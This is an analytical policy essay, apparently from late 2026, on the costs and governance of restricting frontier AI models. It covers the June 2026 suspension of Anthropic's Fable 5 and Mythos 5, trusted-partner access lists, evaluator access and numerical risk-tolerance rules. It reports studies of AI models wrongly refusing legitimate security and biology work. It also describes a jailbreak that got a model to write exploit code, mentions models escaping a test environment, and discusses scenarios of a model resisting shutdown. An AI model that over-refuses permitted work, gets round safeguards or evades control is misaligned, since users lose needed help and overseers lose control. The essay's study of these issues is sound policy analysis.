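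Three more months of delay would give the browser's users no further protection from that flaw, but would cut the hospital's exposure from seven months to four. If the hospital never installs the fix, the extra months merely postpone the attack, which has some value but leaves the hospital no safer in the end. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open release who observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A developer that restricts a model to protect hospitals should therefore help them install fixes as well as find flaws.

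In biology, a seven-month delay could be long enough to introduce new screening rules for DNA orders, if governments moved quickly, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

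## What restriction costs and who pays

Restricting powerful AI models burdens many people who don't intend to misuse them. Some models refuse a large share of harmless requests from security and biology researchers, though there is little evidence of how much work this has delayed. The harm to small firms and other countries is harder to measure. In June 2026, the US government caused a large and probably avoidable disruption when it forced two models offline without giving detailed reasons.

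### The June 2026 export-control order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

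The government's letter didn't explain its security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

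Anthropic replied that, in its tests, three weaker models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same exploit code. The company argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model, because every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks.

On the evidence made public, Anthropic had the better argument. If other available models could do everything in Amazon's report, the added risk was close to zero. Anthropic compared models only on the flaws in that report, so it couldn't rule out that the same method would expose more dangerous abilities. But the company says the method revealed none unique to Mythos. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity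 industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

The order was also poorly targeted. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and most of the foreigners the order excluded had no interest in using one.

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who said "eventually a government takes you at your word". Others suspected the administration was punishing the company for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year.

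On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the order. The conditions in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter were that Anthropic look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

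Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

| Who lost access or money | What they lost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Public users worldwide | Fable 5, though older Claude models still worked | Until 1 July |
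| Selected US organisations | Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Foreign Glasswing partners | Access to Mythos 5 | Many were still waiting on 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Permission to use the company's newest models | 18 days |
| Businesses with Fable built into their software | Working integrations, and staff time to replace them | Until they switched models or regained access |
| Anthropic | Sales, and possibly the confidence of investors before its planned share offering | Sales until 1 July; the effect on confidence is unknown |

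Anthropic's statements don't include a figure for these losses. The company described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Most still had Opus 4.8 and lost only the difference between the two models. Even a small loss per person adds up, though. If a million people each lost ten minutes a day (both numbers are invented) for 12 working days, they would lose 2 million hours, worth $100 million at $50 an hour.

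Some business customers had work to do beyond choosing another model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that could send requests to Fable, even indirectly, and work out which foreign employees could use it. They also had to check that a replacement complied with their contracts and data rules. Companies whose software automatically switched to the newest Claude model were especially exposed.

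### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trusted-partner list

While Fable was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. AsiaOne reports that only customers the administration had approved could use it. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that it had told the government about the partners' participation (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

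OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step towards wider release but said this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks later, and Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* covered the release in July.

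Sol's restriction did less damage than Fable's because it began before the public had the model. People had to wait for Sol, but nobody had to remove it from a working product.

The government hasn't been clear about whether it approves releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report, says two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' AI releases. But in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

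Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary framework under which "trusted partners" would get new models before the public. Officials completed the framework in August but showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. The confusion continued into September, when The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. A company that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether to apply, change its security or plan to do without the model.

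### Security researchers

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of wrongly refused security work. It covers 2,390 requests from student teams in a real competition, who were defending live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs.

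These refusals matter more when an AI agent does the work, because it may not rephrase a refused request or ask a person for help. If an agent has to analyse malware and then harden a system, and the chance of refusal at each step is independent of the other, it has about a 37% chance (0.657 × 0.562) of completing both steps without a refusal.

Telling the models that the work was authorised didn't help. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a sign of an attack, because attackers make them too. This is reasonable, since anyone can claim to be authorised.

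The study is a poor guide to current refusal rates because it tested three 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) and counted vague answers as refusals. Claude refused 19.5% of requests and Llama refused 6.6%, so the rate also depends heavily on the developer.

Developers publish less about newer models. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from Anthropic, reports that the September version wrongly blocks 60% fewer requests, partly because the company now allows the model to look for software flaws. That is an improvement for users, but Anthropic doesn't give the original rate of wrongful blocks.

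A hidden restriction could be worse for an AI researcher than a refusal, because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable or has been deliberately weakened. Without telling users, Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective for certain work on developing AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect only about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Biology researchers

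Biologists face very different refusal rates depending on which model they use. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests, in sets of three. Each set asked for similar work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled germs. The strictest model refused 94.6% of all requests and the most permissive 0.1%.

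Some of those refusals may have been justified. But only a third of the requests were in the harmless group, so even if the strictest model refused everything else, it must also have refused more than 80% of the harmless ones.

A model can refuse often and still be bad at telling risky requests from harmless ones. The researchers measured this ability with Youden's J, the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests, which suggests that its extra caution mostly hurt honest users.

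Other tests give more mixed results. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found significant refusal rates on routine tasks and called them "a real cost to legitimate research". The models also missed many disguised threats. But most of the 52 models in *BioTIER* (2026) answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and its results suggest that developers can block a larger share of dangerous requests without blocking a larger share of harmless ones. The difference may come partly from the questions, since a protein-design task looks more suspicious than a general biology question.

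Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one of the broadest restrictions on biology, redirecting almost all biology requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced these redirections by about 85%, which mainly helped with health questions, education and clinical work. Fable still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. By September, Anthropic had set up an access programme for biology with the US government.

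Anthropic defends the restriction by saying it would otherwise have held back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. A programmer or a lawyer is clearly better off with a model that can't discuss biology than with no model, but a drug researcher gained very little from that compromise. Anthropic also said that Fable could give a weapons developer abilities unavailable elsewhere.

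None of these studies measures how many experiments researchers postponed or abandoned. The evidence is anecdotal. Weidener and colleagues, for example, say they saw one provider answer a routine request and another refuse it in the same week. Researchers who get a refusal can often try another model, which reduces the harm to their research. It also reduces the security benefit, because malicious users can do the same if the other model is capable enough.

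### Small firms outside the programmes

The first customers for a restricted model get a head start on their competitors. A single two-week lead may not matter much, but repeated leads can add up. If developers released six important models a year with a two-week preview each, and the previews didn't overlap, approved firms would have early access for 12 weeks of the year.

Small firms are also less likely to know the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the White House framework are large, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Early access gives large developers time to prepare, whatever the framework contains.

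Even rules that apply equally to everyone can favour large firms. In an invented example, a $50,000 legal review of who uses a model and from where would cost a firm with $1 million in revenue 5% of that revenue, and a firm with $10 billion 0.0005%. The evidence on small firms consists mostly of arguments like this one and complaints about who was invited. A survey of firms that applied for access and failed, or never tried, would be much better evidence.

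### Other countries

Foreign governments learned in June that Washington could cut off their access to an American model overnight. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI, Sobhan reports. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that such restrictions could also push poorer countries towards Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If a restriction moves foreign users to models that no American company can monitor, the United States loses customers and some of its ability to detect misuse.

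The June order probably strengthened a shift that had already begun, though by how much is uncertain. Latin America's Latam-GPT project dates from February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, and many countries wanted their own models for reasons of language and cost.

The restriction probably delays foreign banks in finding flaws in their own systems. From 26 June, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other international partners. If an American bank found and reported a flaw in software that a foreign bank also used, the foreign bank would eventually get the patch too. It would get no such help with flaws in its private code. This is an inference from who had access, as RUSI presents no evidence about losses at particular banks.

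Governments that test models have a clearer complaint. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AISI until the United States had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. A US official said the aim was to protect American systems first. Anthropic didn't give AISI Mythos 5.1, but AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Delaying AISI's tests could also hurt Americans, because its researchers may notice a danger that US testers miss.

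### Independent evaluators

Evaluators need more access than customers do, and limiting that access leaves the public with less reliable information about every other risk. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June with generous technical access, including a version without the usual safeguards. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its published account. Legal review can protect real secrets, but the case for letting a company's communications staff approve an evaluation of its product is weaker.

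In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms of those agreements, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; it can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
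| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

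These are useful projects, and OpenAI is providing some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But the assessors have much less access than employees do. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams. Thezvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

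OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to an NPR report that Head Topics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. In the same report, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise."

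OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some of these limits. RAND's work on algorithmic insights found that research secrets leak through chat messages and conversations, so an assessor with full access to Slack would be a security risk. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting assessors search the messages on a supervised company computer. Controlling which employees assessors can speak to is much harder to justify, because the company may exclude the people who know about a problem.

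Short visits can also make an investigation less reliable. Three researchers who investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

### The case that these costs are worth paying

Defenders of restrictions say most of these burdens are temporary. Fable returned after less than three weeks, Sol reached the public after about two, and Anthropic greatly reduced its biology blocks within two months. This is a good argument for customers who can wait, but a weaker one for those who need the newest model every time, because the restrictions may return with each release.

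Developers and governments can also help organizations that don't get access to a model. The June executive order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities priority for help in finding flaws, according to ISMS.online, the website of a compliance software company. Such help could be more useful to a small hospital than access, since the hospital may have nobody who can use the model. But it does nothing for a small security company that wants to compete with a large one, or for a hospital abroad.

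The third defence is that accepting some limits now may prevent worse ones later. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that AI companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Suppose a serious incident would lead to a six-month shutdown, and stricter safeguards would reduce the chance of one from 20% to 10%. The safeguards would then prevent the loss of about 18 days of access on average. On this argument alone, they would be worthwhile if they took away less than 18 days of users' access, and preventing the harm itself would be a further benefit.

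The June order shows that caution doesn't reliably prevent a shutdown. Anthropic spent a month strengthening Fable's safeguards and worked with US and British government testers before the Commerce Department acted against it. The company's promise to cooperate more closely may make another shutdown less likely, but Lutnick kept the power to impose one.

### Costs that clearer rules would remove

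Much of the damage in June came from how the government imposed the restriction. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to review Amazon's report and block the technique. If the government had sent its evidence first and set a deadline, the company could probably have done most of this work with Fable still online. Users would have had more false alarms from a stricter classifier instead of a shutdown.

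Notice isn't always safe, because attackers might use a serious jailbreak while officials and the developer discuss it. Anthropic has proposed judging a jailbreak's severity by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is for others to find. A jailbreak that scores high on all four would justify an immediate shutdown. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on at least the first two.

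Published criteria would also help firms and foreign governments plan. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold for reviewing models with the European Union's AI Act, which specifies when regulators may demand access. An allied government that knows it will get a model 30 days after the United States can schedule its tests. If it doesn't know whether it will get the model at all, it has a much stronger reason to pay for an alternative.

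Better rules can't remove every drawback of restricting access. A virologist still loses useful help when a developer blocks virology, even if the developer explains the policy perfectly, and a firm outside the first group to get access still has to wait.

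## How much remaining risk is acceptable, and who decides

The companies that build powerful AI models still largely decide how much risk from those models everyone else must accept. The United States has no comprehensive AI law that would let a regulator stop a release. The European Union does have one, but under it each developer first drafts its own test of acceptable risk. Judging whether a company or regulator has set the right limit requires comparing the harm a restriction prevents with the restriction's drawbacks.

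### One rule, three answers

The simplest way to compare them is to add up the expected harm and the cost of restriction, then choose the form of access with the lowest total:

total cost = (probability of disaster × loss) + cost of restriction

Suppose a developer has a model with a dangerous ability and can publish its weights, offer tiered access or lock it up. The numbers in the table are invented, cover one year and are in billions of dollars.

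| Option | Chance of disaster | Cost of restriction | Total if the loss is 200 | Total if the loss is 2,000 | Total if the loss is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 5% | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tiered access | 1% | 15 | 17 | 35 | 215 |
| Locked up | 0.4% | 40 | 40.8 | 48 | 120 |

Tiered access costs $15 billion more than open release and reduces the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points. It is therefore the better choice if a disaster would cost more than $375 billion (15/0.04). Locking the model up costs another $25 billion but reduces the chance by only another 0.6 points, so it is better than tiered access only if a disaster would cost more than about $4,170 billion.

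These break-even points assume that nobody else builds a comparable model. If reproduction by others cancels 60% of each reduction in risk, tiered access leaves a 3.4% chance of disaster and locking the model up leaves 3.16%. The first break-even point then rises to about $940 billion and the second to about $10.42 trillion. Even if the loss is $20 trillion, locking the model up is only about 3% cheaper than tiered access. Reproduction cancels more of the benefit when the capability lag is shorter.

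People can apply this rule to the same model, agree that a disaster would cost $2 trillion, and still reach three different conclusions. Someone who accepts the table will choose tiered access. Someone who thinks reproduction cancels 90% of the benefit will choose open release, which costs $100 billion compared with $107 billion for tiered access. Someone who thinks locking the model up would cost $20 billion rather than $40 billion, perhaps because it is mainly useful inside the company, will lock it up, at a total cost of $28 billion. They disagree about facts, so better evidence could settle some of the disagreement.

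The same rule applies to resilience, because better defences reduce the loss. If they cut the loss from $2 trillion to $300 billion, open release would cost $15 billion and tiered access $18 billion, not counting the price of the defences.

### Where the rule is weakest

The second break-even depends on a 0.6-percentage-point difference that nobody can measure. If locking the model up left a 0.8% chance of disaster instead of 0.4%, the break-even would triple to $12.5 trillion.

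*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts at Oxford, recommends estimating risk numerically wherever possible. A capability test shows what a model can do, but not how likely anyone is to use it for harm or how much damage would follow. According to the memo, cybersecurity is a good candidate for numerical estimates because organisations already report attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Loss of control is much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so widely.

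When a numerical estimate would have too much error, Caputo and colleagues suggest using scenarios instead. The full disaster defines the top risk tier, and partial signs of it define lower ones. For loss of control, the top tier might be a model that copies itself to outside computers and resists every attempt to shut it down. A lower tier might be a model that escapes from a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Developers can use these tiers to decide when to add safeguards, but not whether a particular safeguard is worth $15 billion.

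The loss may also have no clear upper limit. Suppose open release carries a 4.9% chance of a $100 billion disaster and a 0.1% chance of a $100 trillion one. The expected loss is $104.9 billion, and about 95% of it comes from the 0.1% chance, for which there is almost no data. Leaving out that chance because nobody can measure it means assuming it is zero. But if someone counts human extinction as an infinite loss, any restriction that makes it less likely is justified whatever it sacrifices, even if it means never building the model. Comparing expected losses then doesn't help anyone choose between restrictions.

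The rule also adds together costs that fall on different people. If a company expects to pay for only 2% of a $2 trillion disaster, its own loss is $40 billion. Open release then costs the company $2 billion and tiered access $15.4 billion, so it will choose open release even though tiered access is much cheaper for society.

Legal liability can correct part of this. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei says AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. He adds that liability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a $4 trillion disaster. Compensation also doesn't address the objections of people who don't want to face the risk at all. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected, or inferring their tolerance from the risks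 they already accept. A survey would also have to cover the benefits, since a patient whose treatment is delayed by a restriction didn't agree to the delay either.

Finally, the rule treats access as a single decision, although a developer can move from tiered access to open weights but not back. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a disaster would cost $200 billion and a 5% chance that it would cost $3 trillion. The average is $340 billion, which makes open release slightly cheaper, with an expected cost of $17 billion compared with $18.4 billion for tiered access. Now suppose the developer will learn the true figure after six months. If it starts with tiered access and publishes the weights only if the lower figure is correct, its expected cost falls to about $15.1 billion (assuming that risks and costs build up evenly over the year). A developer that expects to learn more soon should therefore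 lean towards restriction at first. This argument is much weaker if the developer has no plan for learning more, or if a competitor is about to publish a comparable model.

### Fixed limits and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Regulators of other dangerous industries deal with some of these problems by setting limits in advance. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested that an industrial activity shouldn't expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and treated a chance below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year on the chance of a single accident that kills 50 or more people.

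Between the upper and lower limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting each further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An English court established this principle in 1949 in a case about a coal mine.

A fixed limit protects people who never consented, because benefits to others can't justify exceeding it. It can also rule out every available option. If the disaster in the example would kill at least 50 people, even the locked-up model would be 20 times over the British limit. The developer would have to find better protection or not build the model.

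The "reasonably practicable" test gives extra weight to safety where the estimates are uncertain. If the loss is $2 trillion, moving from tiered access to locking the model up costs $25 billion and prevents $12 billion of expected harm, so it isn't worthwhile under the simple rule. But if a regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, the developer must lock the model up. This lowers the break-even loss from about $4.17 trillion to $1.39 trillion.

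Both methods still depend on probabilities. Aviation and nuclear regulators can use long records of equipment failures, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI. The meaning of "practicable" is also open to dispute, because a company may argue that a safeguard isn't practicable if using it would lose it customers to a less careful competitor.

Few people have proposed numerical risk limits for AI. Caputo and colleagues illustrate their tiers with a 1% chance of serious harm as acceptable and a 5% chance as unacceptable. Taken literally, these figures would allow tiered access in the example and forbid open release. But 1% is 50 times the British limit for accidents that kill 50 people, so whether it is acceptable depends heavily on how "serious" is defined. The definition of "state-proof" security from the SL5 debate is looser still, allowing a 10 to 20% chance of theft over two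 years, although not every theft would lead to a disaster.

The total risk to society also grows with the number of companies, even if each stays within its own limit. If five companies each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%, almost as high as for open release in the example. To keep the total at 1%, each company would have to stay at about 0.2%. Caputo and colleagues argue more generally that society accepts the combined risk from all developers, while most discussion concerns one company's procedures at a time.

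The leading developers avoid saying exactly how much risk is acceptable by using words instead of numbers. A standard like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is easier to apply than a number but also easier to relax without anyone noticing.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI moved the line

In February 2026, Anthropic openly loosened its pledge to pause, which no longer applies when a competitor already has a comparable model. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about countries, writing that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

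In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company has its full cost but that competitors cancel nearly all of the benefit. This is a good argument about misuse, because a criminal needs only one sufficiently capable model and can use another if Anthropic withholds its own. It is much weaker for theft or loss of control, because each company that trains a dangerous model adds another chance of failure. If one of the five companies, each with a 1% risk, stopped, the total risk would fall from 4.9% to 3.9%. With a loss of $2 trillion, that reduction is worth about $19 billion.

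Critics also object that a safety pledge is useful mainly when keeping it puts the developer at a disadvantage, and Anthropic removed this one as competition intensified. If every developer adopts the same exception, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none will pause.

Anthropic's later conduct has been more cautious than its written commitments. Besides delaying its next model, it plans a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, according to Mathur. During the wait, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. They are evidence that the company will sometimes give up speed for safety, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so next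 time.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already allowed the company to release a model rated Critical, the highest risk level, with stronger safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating for cybersecurity and released it with limits. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI offers fuller access to vetted defenders. It argues that defenders have less and less time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. The company had also shown some willingness to slow down. In August it described a two-week pause in training and tighter security after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

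The main objection is that OpenAI both defined the threshold and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. AISI's December test of Astra without those safeguards showed how much depends on them. Zvi makes a similar objection about the whole industry, that the major developers already test their models but the tests may have no "teeth".

If its safeguards hold, a model at the highest risk level may pose less residual risk than a weaker model with poor safeguards, so releasing it isn't necessarily reckless. But a risk tolerance has to set a limit that a model could exceed. OpenAI could answer its critics better if it had said before testing which results would stop the release, such as a certain success rate for hired attackers.

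### Who can stop a release

The table compares the main arrangements and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who decides what is acceptable | What the authorities can stop | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Each company | Nothing; the company can stop its own work | In use, and open to revision at any time |
| US executive order, June 2026 | The company, after an optional government review | Nothing | In use, with unpublished criteria |
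| White House Accord, September 2026 | The company, with auditors and a board committee | Nothing | Signed by six companies |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company proposes, and the European Commission can object | Sale or use of a model in the EU | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| Frontier Act | The US commerce secretary | Development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A bill, not yet law |
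| Amodei's proposal | A government agency | Public release, internal use and training | An outline for legislation |

#### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and officials have no authority under the framework to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order also sets 30- and 60-day deadlines for federal agencies to improve their own cybersecurity (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026).

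A developer that expects a bad result can refuse a voluntary review, but refusing may be risky. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Companies now know that officials can use other powers, but not what level of risk will prompt them to.

In September the administration turned towards what Trump called "self-policing". Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes as having four layers. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, outside auditors check both, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Its auditors assess whether a company's controls work, but a company with working controls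 can still accept too much risk.

The administration may go further. A new "Super Intelligence Force" is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October (around the start of February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts says the group is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

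#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it.

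The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary and offers one way to show compliance. A developer that signs it must define risk tiers, leave a safety margin, and explain how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also set a "security goal" naming the attackers its protections should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, dishonest insiders and any others the developer expects. The minimum is therefore close to RAND's SL3, and a developer can dispute whether it should expect attacks from a determined state.

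The EU lets the company decide first but gives a regulator the power to reject its decision. This is an advantage over the American system because a developer has to give its reasons to someone who can act on them. Whether the Act covers internal models is less certain, since it mainly applies to models that companies place on the EU market. OpenAI did tell EU regulators about one prominent internal failure, the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

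#### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wants the US government to have stronger powers than either system provides. In June 2026 he proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they can carry passengers. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory outside tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, subject to protections against political favouritism. The rules would apply only to large developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

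In November he proposed extending this power to internal use and training. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his condition that the government follow "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. The wider power would cover models that thieves could steal before release, and the condition would help prevent another unexplained order like the one in June.

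Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Another rule would block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency would set these thresholds and that Amodei proposes no values for them. Under his proposal, the agency would therefore decide how much risk is acceptable.

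Some opponents think this would give the government too much control. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies might use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted similar accusations against Anthropic. The size threshold partly addresses this concern by exempting most small firms, but a growing competitor would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to challenge the leaders.

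Others think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the proposed waiting periods too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any system based on testing, and a reason to keep a wide safety margin and stop training when the tests are inconclusive. People who think no margin is wide enough have a reason to support the ban on "superintelligent" AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed.

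Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. He says the only federal bill the company has lobbied for was an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock wants someone to write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

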